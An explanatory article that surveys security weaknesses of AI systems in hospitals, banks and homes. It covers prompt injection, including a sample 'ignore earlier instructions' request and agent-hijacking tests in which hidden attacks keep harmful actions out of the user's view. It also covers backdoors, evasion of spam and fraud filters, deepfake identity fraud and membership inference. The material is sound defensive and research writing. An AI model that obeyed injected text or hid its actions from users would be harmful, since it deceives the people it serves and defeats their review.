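# Security vulnerabilities of AI systems in medicine, finance and consumer products

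## What counts as a security weakness in an AI system

AI security is the part of computer security that deals with software that learns from examples. Hospitals use such software to read scans and draft letters, banks use it to screen payments, and households use it to answer questions, run appliances and, increasingly, send messages and buy things. The core of the software is a model, which is a very large formula. A training procedure adjusts the numbers in the formula, called parameters, until its outputs match the examples well enough. Because no programmer writes the model's decision rules, an AI system can go wrong in ways that come from the learning itself, in addition to having the same kinds of bugs as any other program.

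Predictive models give a label or a score, for example by flagging a mole as probable cancer or a payment as probable fraud. Generative models produce text, images or sound. The ones people encounter most often are large language models (LLMs), which answer in ordinary language. An LLM that can also use tools, for instance to send email or move money, is an agent. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats predictive and generative systems separately because some attacks work only on one kind.

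NIST's glossary of security terms lists well over a dozen definitions of *vulnerability*. One describes a flaw that could lead to "a failure of confidentiality, integrity, or availability", and discussions of security weaknesses usually start with those three properties.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Confidentiality means that information reaches only the people with a right to it. In *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a clinical example in which a user tells a poorly secured chatbot to ignore its earlier instructions and list every patient with HIV. A bank's assistant also breaches confidentiality if it shows one customer another's balance, as does a home assistant if it lets a visitor find out when the house is empty. Vassilev and colleagues classify such breaches under "privacy", the more common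 term among machine-learning researchers.

Integrity means that nobody has manipulated the system's records or outputs for their own purposes. In a clinic, an attacker might get a model with write access to change a patient's record. At a bank, a fraudster might alter the details of a payment until the fraud filter accepts it. At home, a stranger might get the assistant to unlock the door.

Availability means that people can use the service when they need it. Goh and colleagues imagine attackers who repeatedly request an exhaustive report on the same scan, which slows the service for everybody else. The UK government's guidance *AI Insights*, updated in March 2026, uses the term "denial of wallet" for attacks that run up the computing bill until the owner can no longer keep the system going. A bank could also lose its fraud filter if someone corrupted it so badly that it blocked honest payments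 and staff switched it off. Losing a home assistant is mostly a nuisance, but it is more serious if the assistant also controls the heating.

This scheme doesn't fully cover generative systems, so Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth goal for them, misuse, which means getting around the owner's limits on a system's output. For example, a patient might persuade a chatbot to recommend a dangerous dose. This steals no data and interrupts no service, and the patient is both the attacker and the likely victim.

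### The parts of a deployed system

Goh and colleagues describe a hospital assistant that drafts discharge instructions and prepares changes to a patient's medication, then waits for a clinician to approve them. The training data for such a system would be a large amount of public text and perhaps the hospital's own past notes. Training on this data produces the model, though few hospitals would train one from scratch, since developers mostly adapt existing models. The input is whatever the assistant receives during use, such as the clinician's typed request, the patient's notes, an image or a letter from another hospital. Tools let the assistant change the medication list or place a referral. Ordinary software handles logins, searches records and passes data between the parts. The clinician reads the draft and decides whether to sign it.

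| Part | Attack | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Data poisoning | Plants false or manipulated examples |
| Training data | Backdoor | Plants examples that teach a hidden behaviour, which appears only with a chosen trigger |
| Training data | Membership inference | Works out from a model's answers whether a given person's record was in the data |
| Model | Model poisoning | Changes the parameters directly |
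| Model | Model extraction | Reconstructs the model, or a close substitute, from its answers |
| Input | Evasion | Changes an input so that the model misjudges it; if the change is slight, the result is an adversarial example |
| Input | Jailbreak | Talks the model out of its own safety rules |
| Input | Prompt injection | Supplies text that the model wrongly obeys as an instruction |
| Input | False evidence | Places fabricated facts where the model will read them |
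| Tools | Agent hijacking | Uses an injection to make an agent send, delete or pay |
| Surrounding software | Break-ins, floods of requests | Exploits ordinary flaws, or uses up the computing power |
| The person | Concealment | Makes the visible answer look normal |

An attack often enters through one part of an AI system and does harm through another. A prompt injection arrives in the input but does its damage through the tools the system can use. A backdoor enters through the training data and stays inactive until an input contains its trigger, possibly years later and in a different organisation. Goh and colleagues warn that a hospital may mistake such a defect for an attack on the running system and so look for the cause in the wrong place.

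The person belongs in the table because most people see only the final answer. An agent may log every step, but the logs are long and few users would read them. An attacker who controls what the answer says about the agent's actions can therefore disable the system's last check, the person's review, without altering any software.

### What an attacker knows and can reach

White-box attackers know everything about a model, including its parameters, and can calculate which small change to an input will do the most damage. That is a strong assumption for a bank's private fraud filter, but it is realistic for a model whose developer has put the parameters online for anyone to download. Vassilev and colleagues explain that researchers study the white-box case mainly to learn how a system performs against the worst possible opponent. Black-box attackers can only send queries and look at the answers,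 as any customer can. Gray-box attackers have partial knowledge and may know, for example, the model's design but not its parameters.

Keeping a model secret offers only limited protection. Some attacks that researchers developed on open models also work on closed ones, so an attacker can develop an attack with full access to one model and then use it on another through its public interface.

LLMs made it possible for attackers to do harm with less access to a system. An attacker may have no account and send no queries, and only post text where the system will read it, such as in a web page, an email or a product review. Prompt injection is direct when the user types it and indirect when it is in such material. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public competition on indirect prompt injection, reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, with 464 participants,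 13 models and 41 scenarios, some of them in health care, finance and home automation. Participants controlled one passage in one outside source. In one scenario, the passage was in a marketing email, and the aim was to make an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the day's summary. An attack generally counted as a success only if it caused the harmful action and kept that action out of the answer the user would see.

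Participants' attacks succeeded against every model at least some of the time. Participants saw the whole conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action they had to provoke, which a real attacker usually wouldn't. The results show that controlling a single passage can be enough for an attack to succeed, but they don't measure how often outsiders manage this against products in use.

### Attacks and accidents

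Unlike an attack, a weakness does not require intent. One definition in NIST's glossary covers a flaw that an actor or event may "intentionally exploit or accidentally trigger", and NIST's *threat source* entry also covers both possibilities.

Willison (2024) describes a harmless example in *Accidental prompt injection against RAG applications*. A developer had built a demonstration chatbot that answered questions from the documentation of Willison's software. It used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a collection for relevant passages, combines them with the user's question and gives the whole text to an LLM. When somebody asked about the meaning of life, the chatbot replied as a witty gerbil. The search had retrieved an example command from the documentation that told a model to pretend to be one, because this kind of search always returns the closest passages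 it can find, even when none are relevant.

The gerbil did not result from an attack, but it has the same cause as a deliberate injection. An LLM receives its instructions and its data in a single stream of text, with no reliable marker to tell them apart. Anyone able to edit that documentation could have produced the same effect on purpose, with more harmful content. Vassilev and colleagues compare this weakness to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database runs text from a web form as if it were a command.

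The distinction between accidents and attacks matters for testing because ordinary use causes failures roughly in proportion to how common the problem inputs are, while an attacker can search for a rare one and use it repeatedly. A scan reader that errs on one in ten thousand ordinary images may be very safe against accidents but quite unsafe against someone who can construct an image that causes the error whenever they want.

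### Injected instructions and false evidence

Suppose a letter in a patient's file contains a sentence instructing the software to omit the patient's penicillin allergy from its summary. This is an injected instruction. Now suppose the letter is instead a forgery which states, in the usual clinical language, that tests have ruled the allergy out. The summary may be the same, but the forged letter contains no instruction. The model used the letter as the hospital intended, and a careful doctor might also have believed it.

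Injected instructions and false evidence call for different remedies. If engineers could perfectly separate instructions from data, injected instructions would stop working, but a forged letter would be as effective as before. A hospital has to guard against false evidence by checking where a document came from and whether other records agree with it.

Common terms do not always distinguish planted commands from false evidence. *AI Insights* lists "RAG poisoning", the planting of malicious data in the sources an LLM draws on, which could mean either commands or lies. Some text is also hard to classify. For example, a fake guideline saying that all patients must receive a certain drug reads as a statement of fact but works much like an order. False evidence differs from data poisoning in that it reaches the model during use, after training, and does not change the model's parameters.

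### Attack success rate

Researchers usually report the strength of an attack as an attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts that work or the share of test cases in which at least one of a stated number of attempts works. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, at least one of *k* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the same system can look nearly safe or very unsafe depending on *k*. For example, when *p* is 0.5%, the probability of at least one success is about 39% in 100 attempts and about 92% in 500.

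Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that studies of attacks on AI routinely compare success rates from one attempt with rates from the best of several. They liken this to a drug trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one, which they say no medical journal would accept. They also point out that a person or program has to judge what counts as success, and that judges differ.

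Real attempts are not independent. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and first published in January 2025, describes five hijacking tasks against an agent. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, 25 attempts would have succeeded in practically every case, so attacks must have failed almost every time in some cases and succeeded right away in others. The average also counts all five tasks equally, although their potential harm differed greatly. One task was to send a harmless email to a stranger, while another was to email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and send a ransom demand.

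The skill of the attacker matters at least as much as persistence. On one set of tasks, the strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. After CAISI and British colleagues designed new attacks for the model being tested, the best of them worked 81% of the time. The model dates from October 2024 and is long out of use at the frontier, so these rates don't describe current frontier models. But a low success rate for old attacks is still weak evidence that a system can resist an adaptive attacker, one who studies a defence and changes the attack to suit it.

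An attack success rate depends on its denominator. Participants in a competition run by Dziemian and colleagues made 271,588 attempts and, after seeing the responses, submitted 67,634 of those attempts for judging. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, which is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. The published rates use attempts and range from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least resistant. Persistent participants still got through the most resistant model, so its 0.5% rate does not mean it was secure.

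### The NIST and OWASP classifications

Two classifications appear in most writing on the subject. One is the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues. Its March 2025 edition, still current in December 2026, sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge and access, and by the stage at which they occur. A technique can appear under several goals. Indirect prompt injection, for example, is listed under availability, integrity and privacy. The taxonomy leaves out conventional break-ins and failures that involve no attacker, such as plain inaccuracy.

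The other comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation whose Top 10 for LLM applications ranks risks for people who build and run such systems. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, produced in partnership with OWASP, gives the order of the 2026 edition:

1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency (more tools, permissions or freedom to act than the job requires)
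4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure (leaks of instructions and other text that users should not see)
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in the search behind RAG)
10. Improper output handling

According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the list has the same categories as in 2025, but one has a new name and eight have changed position. A separate list for agents has existed since December 2025.

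For the new edition, OWASP (2026) checked the experts' ranking against thousands of recorded incidents, and the two did not always agree. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP attributes this to teams working hard to prevent it, so that few clean cases reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if attackers had easier ways in or if victims never noticed. The competition's emphasis on concealment gives some reason to take the last possibility seriously. Misinformation, which needs no attacker, is among the most frequent risks in the incident record. Excessive agency, up from sixth place to third, covers damage from "unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated outputs", so it includes both an agent that deletes a file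 by mistake and one that a stranger has tricked into deleting it.

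## Fraudsters learn to get past automated filters, 2004 to 2026

The email spam filter was the first consumer product in which people attacked a learned model for profit. Filters in the early 2000s learned from labelled messages which words were typical of spam. Spammers evaded them by breaking up those words with punctuation and padding their messages with innocent words.

### Spam filters

In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) treated spam filtering as a game between the spammer and the filter's owner. The spammer gains something from each delivered message but loses something with each change made to it. The spammer therefore looks for the changes that will get a message through with the smallest loss, and leaves the message alone if that loss would exceed the gain from delivery. The filter's owner can do the same calculation to identify innocent-looking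 messages that are probably disguised spam.

The researchers tested a naive Bayes filter, the standard type at the time. It weights each word by how much more common it is in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the weights and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. On mail from a linguistics mailing list, the filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages. When a simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, it missed all 481. A filter adjusted for these additions missed 93. Replacing words with synonyms was harder to counter. The ordinary filter missed 408 messages and the adjusted one missed 164.

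These results assume that the spammer knows every weight in the filter and doesn't expect the filter to adapt. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting, the word-adding game never reached a stable outcome. The filter treated words that helped spam get through in one round as suspicious in the next, so the spammer dropped them, and the filter then treated them as harmless again.

Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), measured what a spammer could do with less knowledge. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on about 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. The maximum entropy filter also adds up weights, but chooses them directly to separate spam from legitimate mail. Adding random dictionary words backfired, because spam was already full of them. Words that were common in news articles but rare in spam worked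 much better. Adding 112 of them got half of the blocked spam past naive Bayes, without the spammer having to send any test messages.

A spammer who could send test messages and see which ones got through needed far fewer words, 29 against naive Bayes and nine against maximum entropy. Finding them took more than 60,000 test messages in each case. The maximum entropy filter was more accurate on ordinary mail, so accuracy was a poor guide to security here. Lowd and Meek point out that 100,000 tests are reasonable for someone sending ten million emails, but even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

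Frequent retraining was the only remedy they found effective. After they added disguised spam to the training data, both filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack. This works as long as the owner can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

### A payment filter with three features

A simple fraud filter can work the same way. Suppose a bank adds up points for three features of a card payment and blocks any payment that scores more than 6. A fraudster with a stolen card wants to spend €400 in the middle of the night and have the goods sent to a new address.

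| Feature | Points | This payment | Score | Cost to the fraudster of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 1 per €100 | €400 | 4 | €100 for each €100 given up |
| Time | 0.5 per hour outside the customer's usual hours | 4 hours | 2 | €10 per hour of waiting, for the risk that the owner cancels the card |
| Delivery address | 2 if new | New | 2 | €150 to use the owner's address and intercept the parcel |

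The payment scores 8, so the fraudster has to lower the score by two points. Changing the amount would cost €200, changing the address €150, and waiting four hours €40. The fraudster waits, the score falls to 6 and the bank approves the payment. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, write this kind of cost as Σ *aᵢ* |*xᵢ* − *xᵢᵃ*|, where *xᵃ* is the payment the fraudster wanted to make, *x* is the altered payment and *aᵢ* is the cost of changing feature *i* by one unit.

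Now suppose the bank retrains its filter. Recent frauds have happened at ordinary hours, so the time of a payment no longer separates fraud from honest spending, and its weight falls to zero. The bank also lowers the threshold to 5. The original payment now scores 6 at any hour, and the fraudster's cheapest way past the filter is to cut the amount to €300. The fraud still succeeds, but the fraudster's gain after the cost of the disguise drops from €360 to €300. *Adversarial classification* (2018), which shares its main title with Dalvi and colleagues' earlier paper, describes the same adjustment, in which fraudsters who find that large payments attract attention may switch to smaller, more frequent ones.

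### Card fraud

In real card fraud, attackers have less information and control. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues explain in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) that a filter judges a payment partly by the history of the card and of the shop's terminal. A thief can choose the amount but usually can't see or change how many frauds the terminal has processed that week. Feedback is also scarce. Each test uses a stolen card, which costs money and may stop working, and investigators may still block the card after a payment is approved. Customers' habits change and the bank updates the model, so what the thief has learned goes out of date.

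Card fraud is in one respect easier than altering a medical scan. An altered scan has to look normal to a doctor, but a fraudulent payment can look absurd to a human as long as the software approves it, because investigators see only the few payments that the software rates most suspicious.

*FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack designed for these conditions. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats the ones that earn a reward. The program generates the details of a payment, receives a point if the filter approves it, and adjusts its next attempt. The simulated attacker knows roughly how the filter works but not its parameters, and has no past payments to learn from. For comparison, the researchers tested a simpler attack that imitates a sample of mostly genuine payments.

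They attacked two kinds of filter, each backed by a rule that rejected extreme values. One was a random forest, which is a large set of decision trees that vote, and the other was a neural network, which passes the data through layers of weighted sums. The table gives success rates for two of the harder settings. In the first, the payments were synthetic and the attacker controlled only the details of the payment itself. The second used real European card payments from 2013, and the attacker controlled a randomly chosen quarter of the features.

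| Payments | Filter | FRAUD-RLA, first 300 frauds | FRAUD-RLA, first 4,000 frauds | Best imitation attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Random forest | 24% | 28% | 26% |
| Synthetic | Neural network | 80% | 97% | 33% |
| Real | Random forest | 46% | 64% | 34% |
| Real | Neural network | 88% | 96% | 26% |

Random forests and neural networks were about equally accurate on ordinary data, but one was much easier to attack than the other. In another test, on an artificial problem that both solved perfectly, the attack succeeded about 3% of the time against the random forest and 96% against the neural network. A bank that compared the two only on past payments would have no reason to prefer either.

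If every refusal also meant a blocked card, an attacker facing the random forest on synthetic payments would lose about 228 cards in the first 300 attempts and learn almost nothing. Against the neural network, the attacker would lose about 60, with refusals becoming less frequent. The experiment also made the attack easier by giving an immediate answer to every attempt. The researchers balanced the data between fraudulent and honest payments, whereas real fraud is rare. They say FRAUD-RLA is no immediate threat to any real system.

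Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Foe for Fraud*, assumed a much better-informed attacker. They used 284,807 real payments, 492 of them fraudulent, and gave the attacker full knowledge of a logistic regression, a model that turns a weighted sum into a probability. The attacker shifted every feature by a fixed amount in the direction that made the payment look more legitimate. This cut the share of frauds the model caught from 92% to 56%. Of the 36 altered frauds that the model missed, 34 also got past a random forest that was trained on the same data but that the attacker had not studied.

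A thief probably couldn't carry out this attack. To protect customers, the publisher of the data had replaced most features with mixtures of the original ones, and the attack altered those mixtures directly. In one example, it changed the amount from 19.73 to 17.53 and the time by about two seconds, and moved each of the 28 mixed features by 2.2, in one case from −0.15 to −2.35. Fok and colleagues don't show that any real purchase would produce those values, so their result is better evidence that two models can share a weakness than that criminals can exploit it.

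### Faces and voices in identity checks

A bank that opens accounts online often asks applicants to photograph an identity document and film their own face. Software compares the two faces and looks for signs of a living person, such as blinking or a turn of the head. The software can check only the video it receives, so a fraudster can try to get past it by replacing the camera's output. CyberSec24's *Deepfake ID Checks Surge as Driver’s Licenses Are Targeted* (2026) describes virtual cameras (programs that supply prepared video in place of a live picture) and other software that imitates the phone itself. The video may be a deepfake (synthetic footage of a real person) or a genuine recording stolen from the victim.

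Voice checks have a similar weakness. They compare a caller's speech with a stored sample of the customer's voice. A fraudster who has a recording of the customer can use cloning software to generate new sentences in that voice and play them over the phone.

A case in Shanghai shows that an attacker can fool a model while knowing little about it. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, two people who had operated since 2018 used illegally obtained photographs to pass the face check on a government tax platform. An app animated the photographs so that the faces nodded, blinked and opened their mouths, and a special phone with a hijacked camera sent the video to the platform. The pair issued fake tax invoices totalling 500 million yuan, about $76 million. The Star's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system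 hacked by tax fraudsters* (2021) says the authorities use such invoices to track payments and catch tax evasion. SHINE's *Fraudulent use of people's personal identification in Hongkou* reports that two people in what is evidently the same case received prison sentences, and that fines were up to 70,000 yuan.

More recent cases suggest fraudsters now repeat the method many times. Spanish police arrested a man who had allegedly made 38 attempts to impersonate 30 people and obtain digital certificates, which carry legal weight as signatures. SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026) says he used face-changing software in live video checks, along with a lighting rig that imitated the security features of genuine documents. The software failed briefly, showing his real face on camera. Disrupts' *Fintech built its front door around a face* mentions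 a deepfake fraudster who opened 46 accounts at the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, but it is an AI-drafted interview with the founder of the company Cyberette, which is weaker evidence than a police or court record.

Overall figures are harder to interpret. CyberSec24 reports that deepfake detections by the identity company Entrust rose 165% in a year. Better detection or more customers could account for part of that rise, and the count excludes the fakes that got through. The largest loss in recent reports was at the bank Fideuram. *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud* (McConvey, 2026) reports that fraudsters took €95 million by AI impersonation, but the word "messaging" suggests that they may have deceived people rather than an automated check.

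### Do criminals need the methods that researchers study?

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue that researchers concentrate on powerful mathematical attacks while actual attackers use simple tactics. A gradient measures how a model's score responds to a small change in each feature. Fok and colleagues' attack depends on gradients, as does much of the research on altered images.

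In a public database of AI incidents, Apruzzese and colleagues found none that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradients. They then examined phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords, from a security company's detector in live use. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 of them. Most were unlike anything in its training data, and a small sample of the rest used decades-old tricks. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the teams in first and third place relied only on their knowledge of the field.

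Real systems also have more parts than a typical experiment. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam defences as a series of layers, the first of which block large-scale attacks such as repeated queries. The system responds with a delay, so an attacker can't easily tell which change affected the result. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar point about software that detects network intrusions, and repeats that there is no concrete evidence that a real intruder has used gradients to evade it.

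The evidence from payments mostly supports the objection. Lunghi and colleagues cite earlier work in which most fraudsters apparently did not consider the cardholder's usual spending before first using a stolen card, so they are unlikely to be calculating anything about the filter. Evidence from identity fraud also supports the objection, at least where gradients are concerned. Splaitor's *China's Facial Recognition System*, citing the Xinhua Daily Telegraph, puts the price of a stolen identity at 30 to 250 yuan, roughly $5 to $38, which leaves fraudsters little reason to study the face-matching model.

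But the Spanish case was not simple, since police linked the suspect to more than 320 phone lines on 24 devices. Criminals adopt advanced tools that are cheap and ready to use, as deepfake software now is. The objection depends on cost, so it may no longer apply to other attacks as they become cheaper.

Attackers can get much of the benefit of a gradient without calculating one. In a filter that only adds up weights, the gradient of the score is the list of weights. Lowd and Meek found the most useful of these weights by trial and error, using test messages. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) similarly suggests that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best.

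The lack of recorded incidents is weaker evidence than it looks, because a fraud that passes the filter resembles an honest payment. The customer may dispute it weeks later, but nothing in the dispute will show how the thief chose the amount. Apruzzese and colleagues write "We cannot prove it (yet)" when they consider whether real attackers compute gradients.

Banks have to decide how much to spend on defence without knowing how much of a threat skilled attackers pose. Lunghi and colleagues warned in 2023 that a bank that underestimates the threat leaves itself open to these attackers, while one that overestimates it may accept a less accurate filter, and so block more honest customers or miss more ordinary fraud.

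## Models that reveal the records they were trained on, 2008 to 2026

Someone who queries a model, or only reads the statistics in a published study, may learn about the people whose records were used, much as a fraudster who keeps testing a payment filter learns about its rules. This section covers personal data that leak through a system's normal answers, rather than through databases that companies leave open or injected instructions that make an assistant hand over files.

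### One person's DNA in a pool of hundreds

Genetic studies of disease compare patients with healthy volunteers at hundreds of thousands of positions in the genome where people commonly differ. *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) showed that an individual could be found using only the frequency of each variant in each group. Researchers used to publish these frequencies, assuming this was impossible.

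Their method needs the person's own DNA profile and the variant frequencies in both the study and a reference population of similar ancestry. At each position it computes *D* = |*Y* − *Pop*| − |*Y* − *M*|, where *Y* is the variant's frequency in the person (0, 0.5 or 1, since people carry two copies), *Pop* its frequency in the reference population and *M* its frequency in the study. *D* is positive if the person's frequency is closer to the study's than to the reference population's.

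Suppose a variant has a frequency of 30% in the population, and a person with two copies of it is one of 100 people in a study. That person's presence raises the expected frequency in the study from 30% to 30.7%, so *D* is only 0.007. Chance variation at a single position is much larger, but it goes in both directions and mostly cancels out over many positions, while the person's small contributions add up.

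Homer and colleagues tested this on physical mixtures of DNA, which are harder to analyse than published tables because the measurements are noisy. In every mixture of more than 40 people, they identified every contributor with no false positives, and using 50,000 DNA positions worked about as well as using 500,000. In mixtures of two people, the test also flagged the contributors' relatives, so a parent's profile could be enough to detect a child's DNA in the mixture.

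The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) removed such statistics from its public databases on 25 August 2008. NIH (2008) noted that an attacker would already need a detailed genetic profile of the person and would learn only that the person was in the study, and perhaps in its patient group. NIH reopened access for most studies ten years later. *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers* (Green, 2018) reports no known case of anyone matching a participant this way, except in research meant to show it was possible. NIH kept extra protection available for studies of isolated populations and of rare or stigmatising traits, where being in the study reveals more.

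### Genetic markers from a drug dose

Warfarin, a blood thinner, is hard to dose because the right amount varies up to tenfold between patients, partly for genetic reasons. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) studied a model that predicts the dose as a weighted sum of a patient's age, height, weight, other medicines and genetic variants. They used the model in reverse, to infer information about a patient from the dose, an attack known as model inversion.

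The attacker has access to the model and knows the patient's actual dose and some background, such as age and height. One of the relevant genes has three possible combinations of variants. The attacker enters each one in turn, checks how closely the predicted dose matches the real one, and gives more weight to combinations that are common in the population. The attacker then guesses the combination with the highest total score. These guesses were right up to 58% of the time, compared with 36% without the model. A model built to predict the variants directly did only about five percentage points better.

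Most of this gain didn't depend on whether the patient's record was in the training data. The attack was about four points more accurate for patients whose records were, and only that difference is a leak specific to them. The rest arises because these genes affect the dose, which any accurate dosing model would reveal. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, therefore studied what a model reveals about the people in its training data rather than about people in general.

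### Membership inference step by step

Models often give more confident answers on their training records than on new ones, especially if they are overfitted, meaning that they have learned the quirks of those records as well as the general pattern. Shokri and colleagues exploited this difference as follows:

1. The attacker collects or invents records that resemble the target model's training data.
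2. The attacker trains several "shadow models" on them, ideally with the same method or commercial service as the target, and keeps track of which records each one has used.
3. The attacker feeds each shadow model both its own training records and unused ones, and labels the answers "in" or "out".
4. These labelled answers become the training data for an attack model, which learns to tell the two kinds apart.
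5. The attacker submits the record of interest to the target and gives the answer to the attack model, which judges whether the record was in the training data.

The researchers tested the attack on records of hospital stays in Texas, which included diagnoses and causes of injury such as drug misuse. Google's machine-learning service trained a model on 10,000 of these records to predict each patient's main procedure. The model was right for 66% of its training records but only 51% of new ones, a clear sign of overfitting. For half of the 100 procedures, more than 70% of the records that the attack identified as training records really were, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. For more than 20 procedures, the figure was above 85%.

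Shopping records leaked more. For models trained on 10,000 customers' purchases, the median figure was 94% with Google's service and 74% with Amazon's. Since the data were the same, the difference must have come from how the services trained their models. The attack on Google's model still reached 90% when the attacker had only invented records.

*Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) warns that clinical models are more exposed than models trained on millions of examples, because hospitals often have few patients to train on.

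### When few candidates are members

Shokri and colleagues tested equal numbers of members and non-members, but in a real attack members would usually be rare. If 100 of 10,000 candidates are members, a test that catches 80% of members and wrongly flags 10% of non-members will flag 80 members and 990 non-members. Only 7.5% of the 1,070 flagged candidates are members. In general, the share of flagged candidates that are members is *tπ* / (*tπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)), where *π* is the share of candidates that are members, *t* is the share of members caught and *f* is the share of non-members flagged.

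| Candidates who are members | Members caught | Non-members flagged | Positive calls that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 10% | 89% |
| 30% | 80% | 10% | 77% |
| 1% | 80% | 10% | 7.5% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.1% | 50% |

*Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (2024) argues that Shokri and colleagues, and many later papers, made this base-rate error when they concluded that membership inference threatens patients. The objection is sound for an attacker who runs the 7.5% test on a whole city, because that attacker learns almost nothing reliable about anyone. But the 990 people the test wrongly flags could still suffer if somebody acted on the result.

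But a low rate of correct calls doesn't make a model safe. An attacker who already knows that a colleague attended the clinic starts from a much higher probability than 1%. An attacker can also accept only the clearest cases, as in the last row of the table, and be right half the time about a few people. Carlini, Chien and colleagues therefore argue in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) that researchers should report how many members an attack identifies when it flags at most about 0.1% of non-members. Most earlier attacks did badly by this measure. The team's own attack was ten times as powerful. It compares the model's confidence on a record with that of shadow models trained with and without the record.

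*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) retested that attack on images and on the same shopping records, with training records making up at most 10% of the candidates. The researchers gave the attacker 256 shadow models but trained the target models with ordinary precautions against overfitting. The attack's identifications of training records, which had been almost always right, often became much less reliable. The flagged records also changed considerably when the researchers repeated the training, which makes it hard to say that any particular person is exposed.

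An attacker who correctly infers that a person's record was in the training data usually has the record already, so the harm depends on what being in the data reveals about that person. It reveals little if the data covered everyone a large hospital treated, but if the data covered only patients with HIV, it reveals that the person has HIV.

### Language models that repeat their training text

An LLM produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and training raises the probability of the token that came next in the training text. If the model fits a passage closely enough, someone who types the passage's opening words may get the rest back word for word. Researchers call this memorisation. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and others extracted training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and in 2023 Milad Nasr and others did the same with commercial models, including ChatGPT.

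Removing repeated passages from the training data has a limited effect on memorisation. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, found that a slightly altered copy can contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact one, and that the usual methods for removing repeats leave such copies in place. This may matter for hospital notes, since staff often copy earlier notes and edit them.

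In a Yale study, *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) further trained an existing model with eight billion parameters on 10,000 inpatient records to help it suggest diagnoses. The training raised the accuracy of its first suggestion from 48.6% to 54.8%. When given 500 tokens of a record, the model also reproduced at least 30 consecutive tokens of the original in 28% of its responses, up from 7% before the training. With only 50 tokens, it did so in 2.3%.

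Across 10,000 responses, the model reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected health information, including 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. The number of patients exposed can't be inferred from this total, since a date alone identifies nobody and a name may be a doctor's. The researchers had deliberately left in the identifying details that hospitals normally remove, but removing them would not have solved the whole problem. In 200 responses that overlapped noticeably with the originals, reviewers found 30 identifiers that the detection software had missed, most of them mentions of gender, and 98 other sensitive details, such as alcohol use or a death in the family.

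Stopping the training early only partly solved the problem, because memorisation had already risen substantially by the third or fourth pass through the data, while diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh.

### Remembering a patient or knowing medicine

Three other tests used MIMIC-IV, a research database of hospital records with names removed, and found much weaker leaks. Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, attacked a model that answers questions about patients' records. When they set the attack to flag 1% of non-members, it caught 1.46% of members. If 1% of candidates were members, a flagged candidate would have only about a 1.5% chance of being one. Rewording the questions, as an attacker without the exact training text would have to, made almost no difference.

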